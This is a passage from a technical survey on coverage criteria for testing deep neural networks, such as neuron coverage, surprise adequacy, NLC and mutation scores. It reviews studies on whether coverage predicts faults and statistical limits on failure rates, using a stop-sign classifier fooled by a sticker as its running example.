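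Dividing the range more finely would register this image, because with 100 sections per neuron, an output of 0.88 falls into a different section from 0.90. But the output for a harmless photograph taken a moment later might also fall into a different section, and the coverage figure doesn't distinguish the two images. *DeepGini* (2019) notes that almost all single tests have the same k-multisection coverage. This is because each image gives each neuron just one value, and so reaches at most one of its k sections.

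Full coverage can still miss most combinations of neuron sections. Three neurons with four sections each have 4³ = 64 joint states but only 12 sections to cover, so four tests could score 100% while reaching only four joint states. A layer of 1,000 such neurons has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ joint states, far too many to test. Even tests that reached all 64 states in the small example could miss the sticker, because the clean sign and the attacked one share a state.

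Some criteria count combinations of neurons. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), top-k patterns are the distinct combinations of the most active neurons, and DeepCT applies the t-way counting known from scenario testing to neurons in a layer. The number of patterns can simply equal the number of images tested. Yuan and colleagues ran 10,000 test images through three networks with k = 10 and got 10,000 patterns from each. They also got 100,000 patterns from 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 images.

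TensorFuzz instead groups images whose neuron outputs are close together, and counts the groups. In the example, the sticker image is about 0.035 from the clean sign, so with a distance limit of 0.1 it wouldn't start a new group.

### Neurons as conditions and decisions

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict criterion for ordinary software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car brakes if it has detected a stop sign and the sign is less than 40 metres away. Three tests satisfy MC/DC: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. A program that ignored the distance would fail the last test.

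*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts this idea by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. In the sign-sign version, a test suite covers this pair if it includes two inputs between which both neurons change sign while every other neuron in the condition's layer keeps its sign. Coverage is the share of such pairs that the suite covers.

This criterion is stricter than counting neurons one by one, and the computation it requires grows quickly. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs between them. Yuan and colleagues left this criterion out of their experiments because they found it computationally infeasible for modern networks. The criterion also misses the sticker in the example, where the final score changes from positive to negative but none of the three neurons changes sign, so the images don't cover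 any pair.

### Distance from the training data

A network is more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs, according to *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), so testers should measure how far a test is from the training data. Surprise adequacy makes this comparison using the neuron outputs for each input, known as its activation trace. One version estimates how likely the trace is, given the training traces. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the training traces spread. A third version is a ratio of distances:

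surprise = a / b,

where a is the distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace with the label that the network gave the test, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label.

Suppose the clean stop sign is 0.05 away from the nearest training stop sign, which is 0.5 away from the nearest training image of another sign. Its surprise is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The network gives the sticker image the wrong label, so the comparison now starts from the nearest training image with that label. If that image is 0.48 away from the sticker image and 0.5 away from the nearest training stop sign, the surprise is 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. The neurons' activations have hardly changed, but the surprise rises because its calculation also uses the network's predicted label.

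Surprise has no natural maximum, so testers choose an upper limit U and divide the range up to U into m equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the number of buckets reached, divided by m. With U = 2 and ten buckets, the clean sign falls into the first bucket and the sticker image into the fifth. The sticker image therefore adds coverage unless an earlier test has already reached the fifth bucket, and a faded sign that the network reads correctly might have done so. If a tester doubles U and keeps the bucket width, the same tests give half the coverage.

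The ratio version is slow because it compares each test with every training trace. Yuan and colleagues found that assessing one test set against ImageNet's million training images took more than 12 hours, while the faster criteria took minutes.

### Paths and causes

Other criteria take a whole route through the network as the item to cover, much as path coverage does in ordinary code. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, define neuron path coverage in four steps:

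1. They work backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it. The neurons with the largest positive contributions in each layer form the input's critical decision path. A parameter α controls how many neurons this includes.
2. They extract the paths of all training images and divide those of each label into k clusters.
3. They merge each cluster into one typical path, keeping the neurons that appear in more than a share β of its members.
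4. They compare each test's path, layer by layer, with the typical paths for the label that the network gave it, and record which of m similarity buckets the result falls into.

The similarity between two sets of neurons is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a test's path uses neurons 1, 2 and 5 in a layer, and the typical path uses 2, 5, 7 and 8, they share two neurons out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. Coverage is then

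path coverage = buckets reached / (labels × k × layers × m).

A second version replaces this similarity with the distance between the activation values along the path.

The paths do reflect what drives the network's predictions. Xie and colleagues tested this by setting the outputs of the critical neurons to zero. In a CIFAR-10 network, the path contained about 13% of the neurons in each layer when α was 0.8. Zeroing the path changed every prediction, while zeroing all the other neurons changed only 1.5% of them. The separation was weaker for a network that classified images into ten ImageNet classes, where the path contained about half of each layer and zeroing the rest still changed 13.9% of the predictions.

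The total score is harder to interpret because many of the items may be impossible to reach. Ten labels, four clusters, ten layers and the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues used give 80,000 items. A layer of ten neurons allows at most 32 different similarities above zero, so no test set could fill all 200 of its buckets.

Causal coverage also considers relations between neurons. According to Kim and colleagues, it uses statistical independence tests to capture which neurons influence which others.

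### Inputs, boundaries and altered models

Input distribution coverage, which Kim and colleagues also describe, measures test inputs rather than neuron outputs. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers called latent features, and counts how many t-way combinations of these features the tests include. This doesn't require access to the network under test, but the combinations depend on the autoencoder. If it was trained on ordinary photographs, it may give two signs with different stickers almost the same latent features.

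*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham et al., 2026) also includes decision-boundary coverage, which measures how well tests cover the regions where the network's answer changes. Its software finds points on the boundary by bisection. In a simple version, a program starts with two images that get different answers, checks an image halfway between them, and repeats this on the half where the answer changes. In the sign example, the boundary is where the score is zero. Measured in neuron outputs, the clean sign is about 0.027 from the boundary, and the sticker image is about 0.005 from it on the other side. A measure based on this distance can therefore show how small a change is enough to change the answer, although the tester also has to know which side is correct.

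Mutation testing makes deliberate changes to the model and checks whether the tests notice. A mutant is an altered copy, and tests kill it if they can distinguish it from the original:

mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants.

Testers can create a mutant by altering a trained model directly, or by introducing a mistake into the training process and training a new model. Suppose a mutant of the sign classifier subtracts 2.5 times the output of neuron 2 instead of three times. It gives the same answers as the original for the clean stop sign and the speed limit sign, so the first two tests don't kill it. Its score for the sticker image is 0.09 instead of −0.02, so it classifies the image as a stop sign and the third test kills it. With this one mutant, the third test raises the mutation score from 0 to 100% without changing neuron coverage. The mutant is the model that classifies the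 attacked sign correctly, so killing a mutant shows that two models differ but doesn't by itself establish which one is right.

### NLC and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues argued that most earlier criteria were wrong to treat neurons separately and sort their outputs into discrete states. Their 2021 paper, which appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023, sets out eight requirements for a better criterion:

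1. It should describe the continuous output of a neuron precisely.
2. It should capture correlations between neurons.
3. It should take account of how a layer's outputs are distributed.
4. It should consider the density of that distribution, including sparse regions where unusual behaviour lies.
5. It should be able to use information from the training data.
6. It should allow calculation with matrices, which modern hardware does quickly.
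7. It should be cheap to update when a new test arrives.
8. It should have no parameters for the user to set.

Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the covariance matrix of each layer. The diagonal of this matrix contains the variance of each neuron, which measures how widely its output spreads. The other entries are covariances, which show whether two neurons tend to rise and fall together. For a layer l with m neurons,

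NLC(l) = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j, including each neuron with itself. The total is the sum over all layers. The first two images in the sign example give an NLC of 0.64/9, or about 0.071.

To test whether criteria reflect the variety of a test set, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 real test images with 10,000 noisy copies of only 100 images, and with 100,000 such copies. They reasoned that the real images should score highest. On one CIFAR-10 network, the real images raised k-multisection coverage with ten sections 8.9 points above the level the training data had reached, while the 10,000 noisy copies raised it 40 points. NLC ranked the three sets in the expected order for every image classifier tested.

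Kim and colleagues object that noisy copies that look alike to a person may be quite different to a network. In their measurements, noisy sets made from 100 random images had a spread of activations close to that of the full test set, while sets made from 100 images in a single cluster were nearly 200 times further from it. The expected order is therefore a doubtful standard for judging criteria. But the result for k-multisection coverage is still a problem for a team testing a car, because noise can raise the score without adding any new signs or junctions.

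### The dispute over NLC

Kim and colleagues' more basic objection is to the formula itself, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set is no worse and may be better. The same happens in the sign example, where adding the sticker image, which reveals the failure, lowers NLC from about 0.071 to 0.061.

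Yuan and colleagues knew that the variance could fall and proposed updating it only when it increases. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs 10 and −10 come first, NLC rises to 100 and stays there when 5 and −5 are added. If 5 and −5 come first, NLC rises to 25, and then to 62.5 when 10 and −10 are added.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of the test images affects NLC by shuffling them 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC, as a share of the highest, was 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These differences are modest, and a team could avoid them by fixing the order. But two teams running the same tests in different orders could report different figures, and a small improvement between two test sets might come entirely from the order.

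NLC also has no maximum. It adds up the matrix entries, which loses information. Kim and colleagues give two matrices with the same NLC for three neurons. In one, neuron 1 varies with neuron 2 and neuron 2 with neuron 3, while in the other only neurons 1 and 3 vary together. The last layer also contributed more than 89% of the sum over layers in every case they examined.

They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which is related to the volume that the outputs occupy and differs between the two matrices. The determinant would still be unbounded and could still fall when tests are added. It also needs many tests, because it is zero unless there are more tests than neurons in the layer.

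Yuan and colleagues had already explained in their original paper that they deliberately set no maximum for NLC because developers can't currently eliminate wrong predictions. In their view, neural network coverage isn't directly comparable to code coverage, and testers should try to make NLC as high as they can. They add that even 100% coverage under an older criterion doesn't mean the tests have revealed all of a network's behaviour. In one case, the CIFAR-10 training images alone reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, so no further test could raise the score.

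The two groups disagree more about whether to call NLC coverage than about whether it is useful. Kim and colleagues accept that it can guide a program that generates tests, apart from the problem of its falling values. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to devise surprise adequacy, a rival approach, but readers can easily check their arithmetic. A report on how thoroughly a team has tested a car needs a defined total, which NLC doesn't provide. The older criteria have one, but it is a total of neuron states, not attacks.

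### What each criterion needs, and what 100% would mean

| Criterion | What the tester chooses | Training data | Access to the model | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold | Not needed | Neuron outputs | Every neuron has exceeded the threshold at least once |
| k-multisection | Number of sections | Needed for ranges | Neuron outputs | Every neuron has produced a value in each section of its training range |
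| Boundary | Nothing | Needed for ranges | Neuron outputs | Every neuron has gone below and above its training range |
| Strong activation | Nothing | Needed for ranges | Neuron outputs | Every neuron has gone above its training range |
| Top-k | k | Not needed | Neuron outputs | Every neuron has been among the k highest in its layer |
| Sign-sign (MC/DC) | Nothing | Not needed | Neuron outputs | Every neuron has been shown to switch each neuron in the next layer |
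| Surprise coverage | Upper limit and buckets, often a layer | Needed for comparison | Neuron outputs | Tests have reached every level of surprise up to the limit |
| Neuron path | α, β, clusters and buckets | Needed for typical paths | Outputs, weights and gradients | Tests have reached every degree of similarity to every typical path |
| Input distribution | Autoencoder and t | Needed to train the autoencoder | None | Tests include every t-way combination of latent features |
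| Decision boundary | Precision and extent of the search | Depends on the method | At least the model's answers | Tests cover all of the boundary that the search found |
| Mutation score | Number and kinds of mutants | Needed for retrained mutants | The model or its training program | Tests distinguish every mutant from the original |
| NLC | Nothing | Optional | Neuron outputs | Undefined, because there is no maximum |

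Some of these maximums cannot be reached. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so if its lowest training output was zero, no test can bring its output below the training range. A network made entirely of such neurons could reach at most 50% boundary coverage. Driving neurons far outside their ranges can also require images that no camera would produce.

None of the definitions requires the network's answers to be correct. In the sign example, the testers could reach full neuron coverage by adding one image that activates neuron 3, and the sticker would still fool the network. Experiments are needed to determine whether high scores tend to go with fewer remaining faults.

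### Scattered tools

These criteria are also hard to compare in practice. Kao and colleagues report that researchers usually release them as separate prototypes with different installation steps, data formats and settings. Some have no public code, and others depend on broken software packages. Kao and colleagues also cite recent interviews in which engineers who work with neural networks described the available tools as difficult to use.

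ADEPT, a framework by Kao and colleagues, implements neuron coverage, the DeepGauge criteria, two versions of surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, decision-boundary coverage and mutation scores. Users run them all with the same commands and can save intermediate results, such as neuron ranges, for reuse. ADEPT supports models built with the Keras library and doesn't yet include NLC, neuron path coverage or causal coverage. The paper describes the software but doesn't compare how well the criteria work.

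ADEPT also has default settings, which make a first measurement easier but can hide choices that strongly affect the result, such as the threshold for neuron coverage.

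## Does higher neural coverage find more faults?

A high neural coverage score supports a claim about a system's remaining weaknesses only if experiments show that the two are related. Researchers have compared the coverage of test sets with the number of errors networks make on them, searched for errors by raising coverage, and retrained networks on the resulting images. Most of the results are negative. The exceptions suggest that coverage may be useful, but not for supporting safety claims about remaining weaknesses.

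### Adversarial examples and test-set size

The early evidence for neural coverage came from the researchers who invented the criteria. Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples from standard attacks to an ordinary test set and found that most of their coverage scores rose. Other researchers supported surprise coverage with the same kind of comparison. Because adversarial examples raised coverage, coverage seemed to measure how well a test set reveals errors.

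But the enlarged test sets also contained twice as many images. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, measured the effect of adding images on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their first 5,000 ordinary test images gave k-multisection coverage of 61.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77%, even though the network reads almost 99% of ordinary images correctly.

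This is partly arithmetic. In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections, and each image gives each neuron only one value. If each value were equally likely to fall in any section, 800 images would reach about 55% of the sections and 1,600 images about 80%, whatever the images showed. Real values are less evenly spread, but the effect is similar. A fair experiment must therefore compare test sets of equal size.

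The same problem occurs with ordinary code. Yan and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness when they held the number of tests constant.

Li, Ma and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They suspected that an attack's search for errors contributes more to finding adversarial examples than coverage does. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises their argument that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for ordinary errors. The criteria were too coarse for the sign classifier in the previous section, because the clean stop sign and the one with the sticker fell into the same sections for every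 neuron. Ordinary errors are rare, so most of the sections that a test set reaches are unrelated to them. Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors in it when they used ordinary images.

### Searching for errors by raising coverage

If coverage is a good guide, a search that raises it should find more errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by modifying two attacks that already work well. They added a third term to what one of them minimises:

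size of the change + attack loss + λ × unevenness of the neurons' outputs,

where the attack loss falls as the answer gets worse. The last term penalises a layer in which a few neurons are very active and the rest are quiet. A larger λ pushes more of the quiet neurons over the threshold, which raises neuron coverage.

The team generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, and measured neuron coverage at four thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the new term raised coverage by an average of 17% of its starting value.

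Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were strong and positive (above 0.7), and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations came from one small digit network under one attack. Under the other attack, the same network had correlations of −0.16 and −0.10 at the same thresholds. Across all the experiments, the average attack success rate fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000.

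Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured realism with two standard scores for generated images and found that higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 correlations. For a team testing stop signs, an unnatural image may show changes that no sticker or lamp could produce.

They also measured how evenly the network's answers were spread across the labels, using Pielou's evenness, a score from ecology. With ten possible labels, the score is 1 if 100 images are divided equally among all ten, and about 0.30 if half get one label and half another. Higher coverage was associated with less even answers in 21 of 64 cases and with clearly more even answers in only three. Images given some labels activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage tends to favour those labels.

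Some of the drop in successful attacks may have little to do with coverage. Any extra condition gives an attack less freedom to find errors, so a condition unrelated to neurons might have had a similar effect. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they don't claim it is useless.

### Comparing a hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks including the originals.

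They measured each network's robustness in two ways. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. The CLEVER score estimates how far an attacker must change an image before the network's answer changes. They compared every pair of networks using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the network with higher coverage is always the more robust one and −1 if it never is.

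Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. At a correlation of −0.25, the network with higher coverage would be less robust in about 62% of pairs. The only positive correlation was a weak one between the CLEVER score and strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

Every network for a given dataset was tested on the same standard images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. The comparison therefore doesn't directly test whether a team with one network would gain from more coverage. Architecture also affected the results, and networks in the GoogLeNet family often showed correlations opposite to those in other families.

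In a second analysis, closer to what a carmaker might do, Dong and colleagues added the adversarial examples to the test set, recorded how much coverage rose, and compared this with the gain in robustness after retraining. No criterion correlated positively with the gain, and top-k coverage correlated negatively with it on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that fixing a bug leaves most of a program's code unchanged, while retraining may produce a rather different network with weaknesses of its own.

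### Retraining on images that raise coverage

S. Yan, Tao and colleagues, a separate team from Yan, Chen and colleagues, examined retraining more closely in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). They used DeepHunter, a program that randomly alters images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or adding noise, and kept the images that both fooled the network and raised its coverage. They added these to the training data in stages, each with at least as much coverage as the one before, and retrained the network at each stage. The quality of the retrained networks didn't rise steadily with coverage.

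Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a larger network and an additional set of satellite images, and got the same result. They also added a control, training one group of networks on misread images that raised coverage and another on misread images that did not. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the first group should do better. The team compared the groups on 11 measures, including how often attacks fooled the networks and how confident the wrong answers were. None of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487), though a small benefit might still exist.

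Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks. The gradient attacks produced significantly more errors (p < 0.001), which agrees with the earlier study. But the two approaches found different errors. Networks retrained against gradient attacks did worse than the original networks on DeepHunter's images.

This last result gives testers some reason to use a program like DeepHunter alongside gradient attacks. It doesn't show that coverage helped, because the random changes might have found the same errors without it. Yang and colleagues checked whether the difference came from rotation, blurring and similar changes, which gradient attacks can't make. A version of DeepHunter restricted to changing pixel values still found errors that the retrained networks couldn't handle.

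### Where coverage does follow errors

Yan and colleagues reached the most positive conclusions about coverage. They used ten combinations of network and dataset, including speech and text. For each combination they assembled 500 test sets of 800 inputs, in which between 0% and 70% of the inputs were errors, most of them from attacks. They then measured Spearman's correlation between coverage and the share of errors. This correlation is 1 when both measures rank the test sets in the same order.

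They repeated this with test sets drawn from only a tenth of the labels, which for CIFAR-10 means one kind of object. In a third experiment, they kept the share of errors at 50% and varied the number of labels. The results for a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 illustrate the pattern. Each cell gives the lowest and highest correlation across four attacks.

| Criterion | With share of errors, all labels | With share of errors, one label | With number of labels |
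|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.11 to 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Top-k | −0.17 to 0.44 | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| k-multisection | −0.87 to −0.54 | 0.32 to 0.93 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Importance-driven | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| Boundary | −0.11 to 0.59 | −0.22 to 0.80 | −0.93 to 0.45 |
| Surprise, by likelihood | 0.80 to 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.86 | −0.75 to −0.61 |
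| Surprise, by distance | 0.32 to 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.73 | −0.78 to −0.64 |

Importance-driven coverage uses only the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. It groups each neuron's activation values into clusters and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach.

Neuron coverage and top-k coverage increase mainly with the variety of objects in a test set. Different neurons respond to different kinds of object, so a test set with more labels activates more of them. Once all the labels are present, misclassified images add little coverage, because a cat that the network mistakes for a dog activates much the same neurons as a real dog. In a test set of only cats, the same error activates neurons that the other images do not. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend generating tests from one label at a time.

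If a test set contains only photographs of stop signs, a rise in neuron coverage could hint that the network is processing some of them as other signs. Adding photographs of every other sign to the test set would remove that hint. Whether higher coverage suggests errors also depends on the network. For a different CIFAR-10 network, k-multisection and importance-driven coverage correlated negatively with errors even within a single label.

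Surprise coverage did better with all the labels present. On the digit network, both versions had correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 under every attack. But on a network that assigns images one of 100 labels, the distance version had correlations between −0.60 and −0.26. The results also depend on the upper limit that the tester sets for surprise. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the correlation fell steadily as the team lowered the limit to exclude the most unusual inputs. Yan and colleagues found no published guidance on where to set this limit.

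In this design, a high surprise score means that the test set contains many errors. That helps a team with a million unlabelled photographs choose 800 for people to check. It gives no information about errors outside the test set, so these results don't support a claim about remaining faults.

### Counting faults instead of errors

The experiments so far count wrong answers or measure how easily an attacker can produce them. A test set with 30 photographs of the same faded sign, all misread for the same reason, would score higher on the count than one with ten errors from ten different causes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate errors by cause, because sorting them by hand would take enormous effort.

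Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, automated the sorting in four steps:

1. They ran the network on its training and test images and collected every image that it misread.
2. They passed these images through VGG-16, a network trained on millions of photographs, which describes each one by 512 numbers. They added the correct label and the wrong one.
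3. They compressed the 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, because clusters are hard to find in high-dimensional data.
4. They used an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points, and counted each group as one fault.

| Images | Network | Misread images | Clusters | Average per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 | 82 |
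| Clothing | LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 3,575 | 177 | 20 |
| House numbers | LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |

The LeNet-5 digit network made more than twice as many errors as either CIFAR-10 network but had about half as many clusters, so the number of errors is a poor indicator of the number of faults.

As an alternative to coverage, the team considered three measures of how varied a set of images is. Geometric diversity, the most successful, is

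G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ),

where each row of V contains the VGG-16 features of one image. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Replacing the second image with a more similar one, (0.8, 0.6), lowers it to 0.36, and using the same image twice gives 0. The calculation doesn't require running the network under test, which helps when a supplier keeps the network secret.

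For test sets of ordinary images, geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults, while the coverage criteria did not. In preliminary experiments that counted wrong answers instead of faults, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count.

The comparison may favour diversity, however, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues calculate diversity from VGG-16 features and define faults as clusters based on mostly the same features. A test set that spreads widely across those features will tend to include inputs from more clusters, even if some clusters don't correspond to separate causes.

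To check for this problem, they retrained the network with 85% of the images in a cluster and tested it on the remaining 15%, expecting it to improve if the images shared a cause. They consider the approach validated, but because of cost, they checked only the ten largest clusters and two networks.

Two other details limit what the results imply for a well-built system. The LeNet-5 digit network classified only 87.85% of test images correctly, whereas a network of the same type in the experiments by Yang and colleagues reached 98.93%. The clustering also discarded 56 to 213 misread test images per network because they fitted no group. Some of these may be single examples of rare faults, which are the most important to count when making claims about remaining vulnerabilities.

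### Steering and person detection

Most of this evidence comes from networks that assign one label to a small image. A car's perception system also has to locate objects, track them and estimate distances, and far fewer experiments cover these tasks.

Two of the studies included networks that calculate a steering angle from a camera image. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the angles into two-degree steps and counted a change of step as an error. The 12 correlations they calculated between neuron coverage and successful attacks for these networks ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

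Yan and colleagues found stronger correlations, but their sign sometimes changed with the network or the kind of error. They tested two versions of a steering network and caused errors in two ways, by covering parts of the image with patches and by changing the lighting.

| Criterion | Original version, patches | Original version, light | Version with dropout, patches | Version with dropout, light |
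|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.65 | −0.76 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Top-k | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| k-multisection | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Boundary | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −0.65 |
| Surprise, by likelihood | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons, so the two versions of the network are similar, but higher neuron coverage went with more light-related errors in one and fewer in the other. A team could not interpret its neuron coverage score without already knowing which pattern its own network followed. Surprise coverage was more consistent, with a positive correlation in all four cases.

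Pavlitskaya and colleagues studied person detection in crowds with YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. They held out about 5,000 training images and altered them. The alterations included changes in brightness, contrast and scale, and an attack called Daedalus. They looked for altered images on which the detector's performance dropped sharply, then retrained the detector with those images.

They ran this procedure with two definitions of a bug. One required only the drop in performance, and the other also required the altered image to produce higher coverage than the original. They tried neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. Retraining produced average relative gains of 26% to 64%, depending on the type of robustness. They detected no further improvement from adding the coverage condition.

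This result agrees with the control experiment by Yang and colleagues, in a task much closer to driving, but it covers only one detector, one dataset and three criteria. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured the coverage of single images rather than whole test sets, so their result is about using coverage to choose images.

None of these experiments involved lidar, radar, tracking or a printed pattern in front of a real camera. Even if coverage were reliably linked to errors in single images, that link would need to be checked again for a whole vehicle, because the vehicle may keep a sign in memory after the camera stops detecting it.

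### Why the studies disagree

The studies appear to answer the same question, but they compared different things.

| Study | What varied | Where the errors came from | What coverage should have predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | How hard the search pushed for coverage | Two gradient attacks | Share of images that fooled the network |
| Dong and colleagues | The network, then the retraining data | Three gradient attacks | Robustness scores |
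| Yang and colleagues | Images for retraining | Random image changes and gradient attacks | Quality of the retrained network |
| Yan and colleagues | Share of errors or number of labels in the test set | Mostly attacks | Share of errors or number of labels |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | The test set | Ordinary images | Number of clusters of errors |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | Rule for choosing retraining images | Image changes and one attack | Performance of the retrained detector |

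How well coverage tracks errors depends heavily on the source of the errors. Yan and colleagues found that boundary coverage and strong activation coverage tracked errors on image classifiers mainly when the errors came from FGSM. This attack changes an image in one step and does less than the other three attacks to keep the change small. Its images often push neurons outside their training range, so the two criteria may have measured how unusual the images were. A sticker that looks harmless to drivers might leave every neuron within its training range.

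The studies also tested different uses of coverage. Yan and colleagues measured whether coverage distinguishes test sets with many errors from those with few, and in some conditions it did. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured whether deliberately raising coverage produces more errors, and it usually didn't. Both results can be true because a search can find easy ways to activate neurons that have nothing to do with errors.

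### What a claim about remaining faults would require

High coverage would imply that few faults remain only if the uniformity hypothesis from scenario testing also held for neural items. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that adversarial examples violate it.

Higher coverage would also have to go with more faults, rather than more wrong answers, among test sets of equal size. The link would have to hold for the errors that matter for driving, including those caused by stickers and lamps, and for networks on which nobody has yet checked it. The reversals between two versions of the same steering network make this last condition doubtful.

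Even a strong correlation between coverage and faults found wouldn't show how many faults a test set misses. Suppose that one test set finds 60 of the 177 clusters in the ResNet-20 experiment and another, with higher coverage, finds 120. Coverage ranks them correctly, but the better one still misses 57. The researchers know the total only because they had already collected and clustered the network's errors on all the training and test images. A carmaker doesn't have that total and can't get it from coverage.

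A criterion that met all these conditions would support the claim that few faults remain, but it would not show that those faults are hard to find for an attacker who can follow the gradient.

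## Can statistics bound the vulnerabilities that nobody has found?

A carmaker can't count the faults its tests have missed, and coverage doesn't estimate them, but the test results provide some evidence. A long series of tests without failures limits how often the system can fail under the same conditions, and a series that keeps finding new kinds of failure suggests that more remain. Statisticians have formulas for both inferences, but the formulas depend on how the testers chose their tests, so the results may not apply to an attacker who chooses differently.

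### A run of clean tests

Suppose a simulated car approaches a stop sign 3,000 times, in conditions that a computer draws at random, and registers the sign every time. If each approach fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, that is about 5%, and for any larger p it is smaller still. The testers can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about 0.1%. To get the limit for any number of tests, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

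p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The 95% means that if the car really failed more often than the limit, fewer than one such series of tests in 20 would produce no failures. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the car is this reliable, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) describes an older formula that does start from a prior belief, Laplace's rule of succession. It treats every failure probability as equally plausible before testing and estimates the chance that the next test fails as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of tests so far, all without failure. After 3,000 such tests, this is about 0.033%, which is a best guess rather than a limit.

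The limit is valid only if the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are video frames from 30 approaches, neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. The limit for 30 tests without a failure is 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions that the computer drew from. If 1% of the approaches had a low sun, the car could miss the sign on one in ten of those and still have an overall failure rate of 0.1%. If none of the approaches had a sticker on the sign, the limit doesn't cover signs with stickers.

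Setting a lower limit on the failure rate takes many more tests. To claim at most one failure in a million, the team needs three million approaches without a failure. Simulating them at ten seconds each would take a computer almost a year, and real approaches at five minutes each would take 28 years of continuous driving. Software testers can run far more tests. Böhme recalls that researchers once thought reliability beyond 100 million failure-free runs would probably remain untestable forever. By the time he wrote, Google's testing service was running about 10 trillion tests a day.

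### Testing as species discovery

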